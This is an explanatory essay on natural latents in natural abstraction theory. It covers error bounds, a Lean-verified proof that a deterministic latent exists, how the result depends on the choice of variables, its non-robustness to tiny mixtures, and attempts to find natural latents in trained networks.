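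Even under the weaker condition, the coin's bias is only a rough natural latent. A second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information about the bias, and this figure doesn't shrink as the batches grow (worked). For two batches of 1,000 flips, the total error is 1 bit, compared with about 3.9 bits of shared information. The shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batch size doubles.

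A stochastic latent can be easier to find, so it would be useful to know that a deterministic one with comparable error always exists. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that its errors need be at most about nine times as large, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) gives a new proof that, for any two finite variables, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic one. Lorell produced the proof with the help of language models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

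The original C was 1,771. Contributors reduced it to 96 in the comments, and one reported a lower bound of about 1.95. Another reader independently formalized the conjecture and confirmed that the Lean proof also covers that version.

The result is reassuring in principle but still too loose for most uses. An empty latent is deterministic, and its total error equals the information the two parts share. The theorem's guarantee therefore improves on the empty latent only if the best stochastic latent's error is less than 1/96 of the shared information. For the coin's bias, whose error is 1 bit, the batches would have to share more than 96 bits, which would take over 10⁵⁸ flips per batch (worked).

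### Which idealizations remain

Unlike the telephone theorem, the natural latents result does not require infinite distance. Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain in which, over some number of steps, one component of the state is almost certainly conserved while the rest is scrambled. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states.

The earlier message, which contains a fine detail and a coarse fact, behaves this way. Each step flips the detail with probability 0.1 and the fact with probability 0.0001. Let Λ be the fact in the original message (worked).

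| Steps between the two messages | Mediation error, in bits | Redundancy error, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 96 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0 (to any reasonable precision) | 0.987 |

The fact is a good natural latent after 12 steps and a fair one after 96. After one step, the messages still share the detail, and after 10,000 steps even the fact is nearly lost.

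*Independence* is still required, but in a much weaker form. KPD needs independent observations and gKPD needs a sparse graph, but here only the two chosen parts must be independent given Λ. The variables within each part can depend on each other in any way, so dense connections don't rule out a natural latent.

The mediation condition is still hard to meet for text. By Chen and colleagues' fitted curve, the two parts of a 4,096-token passage share roughly 2,070 bits. A label for one of 1,000 topics carries at most 10 bits, so the parts still share at least about 2,060 bits given the topic. An ordinary concept such as a topic can therefore satisfy the redundancy condition but fall far short of mediation.

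The natural latent conditions also don't imply an *exponential form*. A natural latent identifies the shared information but gives no formula for the distribution of the details given Λ, which gKPD was supposed to provide. A natural latent also needn't be small. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the natural latent is the entire contents of X₁.

The same goes for two noiseless layers that each determine the prompt exactly, because the prompt is then an exact natural latent between them. To find a more abstract latent, a researcher must either add noise or choose different parts, such as two passages of text.

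*Encoding* remains a problem because the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Computing Alice's latent from Bob's could still be impractical, as with the one-way permutation.

### The choice of variables

Natural latents also depend on how the system is divided into parts. Let S, U and V be independent fair bits. If X₁ = (S, U) and X₂ = (S, V), the natural latent is S. If instead X₁ = S and X₂ = (U, V), the parts contain the same three bits but are independent, so the natural latent is empty.

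This matters in practice for neural networks because the axes of an activation vector are partly arbitrary. Two jointly normal activations with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99 have 2.8 bits of mutual information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference (up to scale), which are independent, so the mutual information drops to zero (worked). The network still computes the same function if the adjacent layers' weights can absorb the rotation.

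Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection to Wentworth's earlier definitions. He replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours certain ways of dividing up the world, since nobody has reason to mix the states of five distant patches of space into one variable. How someone describes each patch internally doesn't change the information it shares with other patches.

One reviewer remained unconvinced. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This description is reasonable even though it mixes all the particles. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a global one.

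Wentworth's argument is stronger for the world than for a network's activations. Tokens and layers provide fairly natural divisions, but the thousands of numbers in one residual-stream vector have no comparable spatial layout. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume, rather than derive, a division that both agents agree on.

The proven error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so the recommended approach is to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of as 1,000 separate variables.

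### Tiny mixtures

The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents' predictions agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can go wrong if they don't.

Let X₁ and X₂ be million-bit strings. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the strings being independent. Bob is almost certain that they are independent, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to an exact copy. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of each string.

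Alice's natural latent is X₁, with a redundancy error of about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹ bits. Bob's is empty, with a mediation error of the same size. Both are almost perfect natural latents, even though Alice's contains a million bits about the data. So no general theorem can guarantee that a small KL divergence between two agents' distributions keeps their natural latents similar.

Several readers doubted that this is a defect, since fifty bits is overwhelming evidence and a decisive experiment can reasonably change which concepts a scientist uses. One reader added that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate latent for each instead of deriving one for the mixture. Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything they expect to see, so the example mainly shows that KL divergence can be a misleading measure of agreement.

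The warning matters for language models because an average difference of only 0.05 bits per token between two models' next-token predictions adds up to a divergence of 50 bits over 1,000 tokens. Such a small difference per token could come from harmless variation in wording or from a rare disagreement about how distant parts of a text relate, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

One partial repair constructs each agent's latent by redrawing every part given the others. In the example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X, but the distributions of X given a latent's value differ by only about 100 bits on average. An addendum to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound includes a factor equal to the number of variables. Another approach, described in *A Robust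 Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, requires a latent to stay approximately natural when the weights in a mixture change. Such a latent is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture.

### Looking for natural latents in trained networks

Wentworth's short accounts of his own experiments concern earlier versions of the theory. In 2022 he reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, and that this "basically did not work". He said that calculating what he called local natural abstractions in an image-generating network "worked quite well". That summer he also ran fairly simple checks on MNIST networks, looking at information at a distance instead of redundancy. These accounts include no measurements, so they are weak evidence either way.

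Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed a more specific test on MNIST. A researcher would first train a model of the distribution of digit images, then train a function Λ(X) to keep as little information about the image as possible while making each of the 784 pixels nearly independent of the others given Λ(X). They hoped Λ(X) would contain the digit and the handwriting style. They warned that the optimization might be intractable, that the image model might assign high probability to images that don't look like digits, and that Λ(X) might be hard to interpret even if it contained the right information.

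The withdrawn proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, suggests a simpler search that doesn't depend on the invalid step. The search is for three variables in a data set such that each mediates between the other two. Each variable is then a stochastic natural latent for the other two. Testing this for whole layers would still require estimating mutual information in thousands of dimensions, which is difficult.

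Neither the 2025 paper nor Wentworth's latest yearly plan, *The Plan* (2025), reports a natural latent computed in a trained network. Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but says his main focus is now finding the next one. He lists several problems that natural latents leave open, including how to represent the shared information, derive laws relating high-level variables, and sample low-level details given a high-level summary. He thinks it is even less well understood how a network represents structure in its environment. He writes that natural latents and the telephone theorem might be relevant to that question but don't address the core of it.
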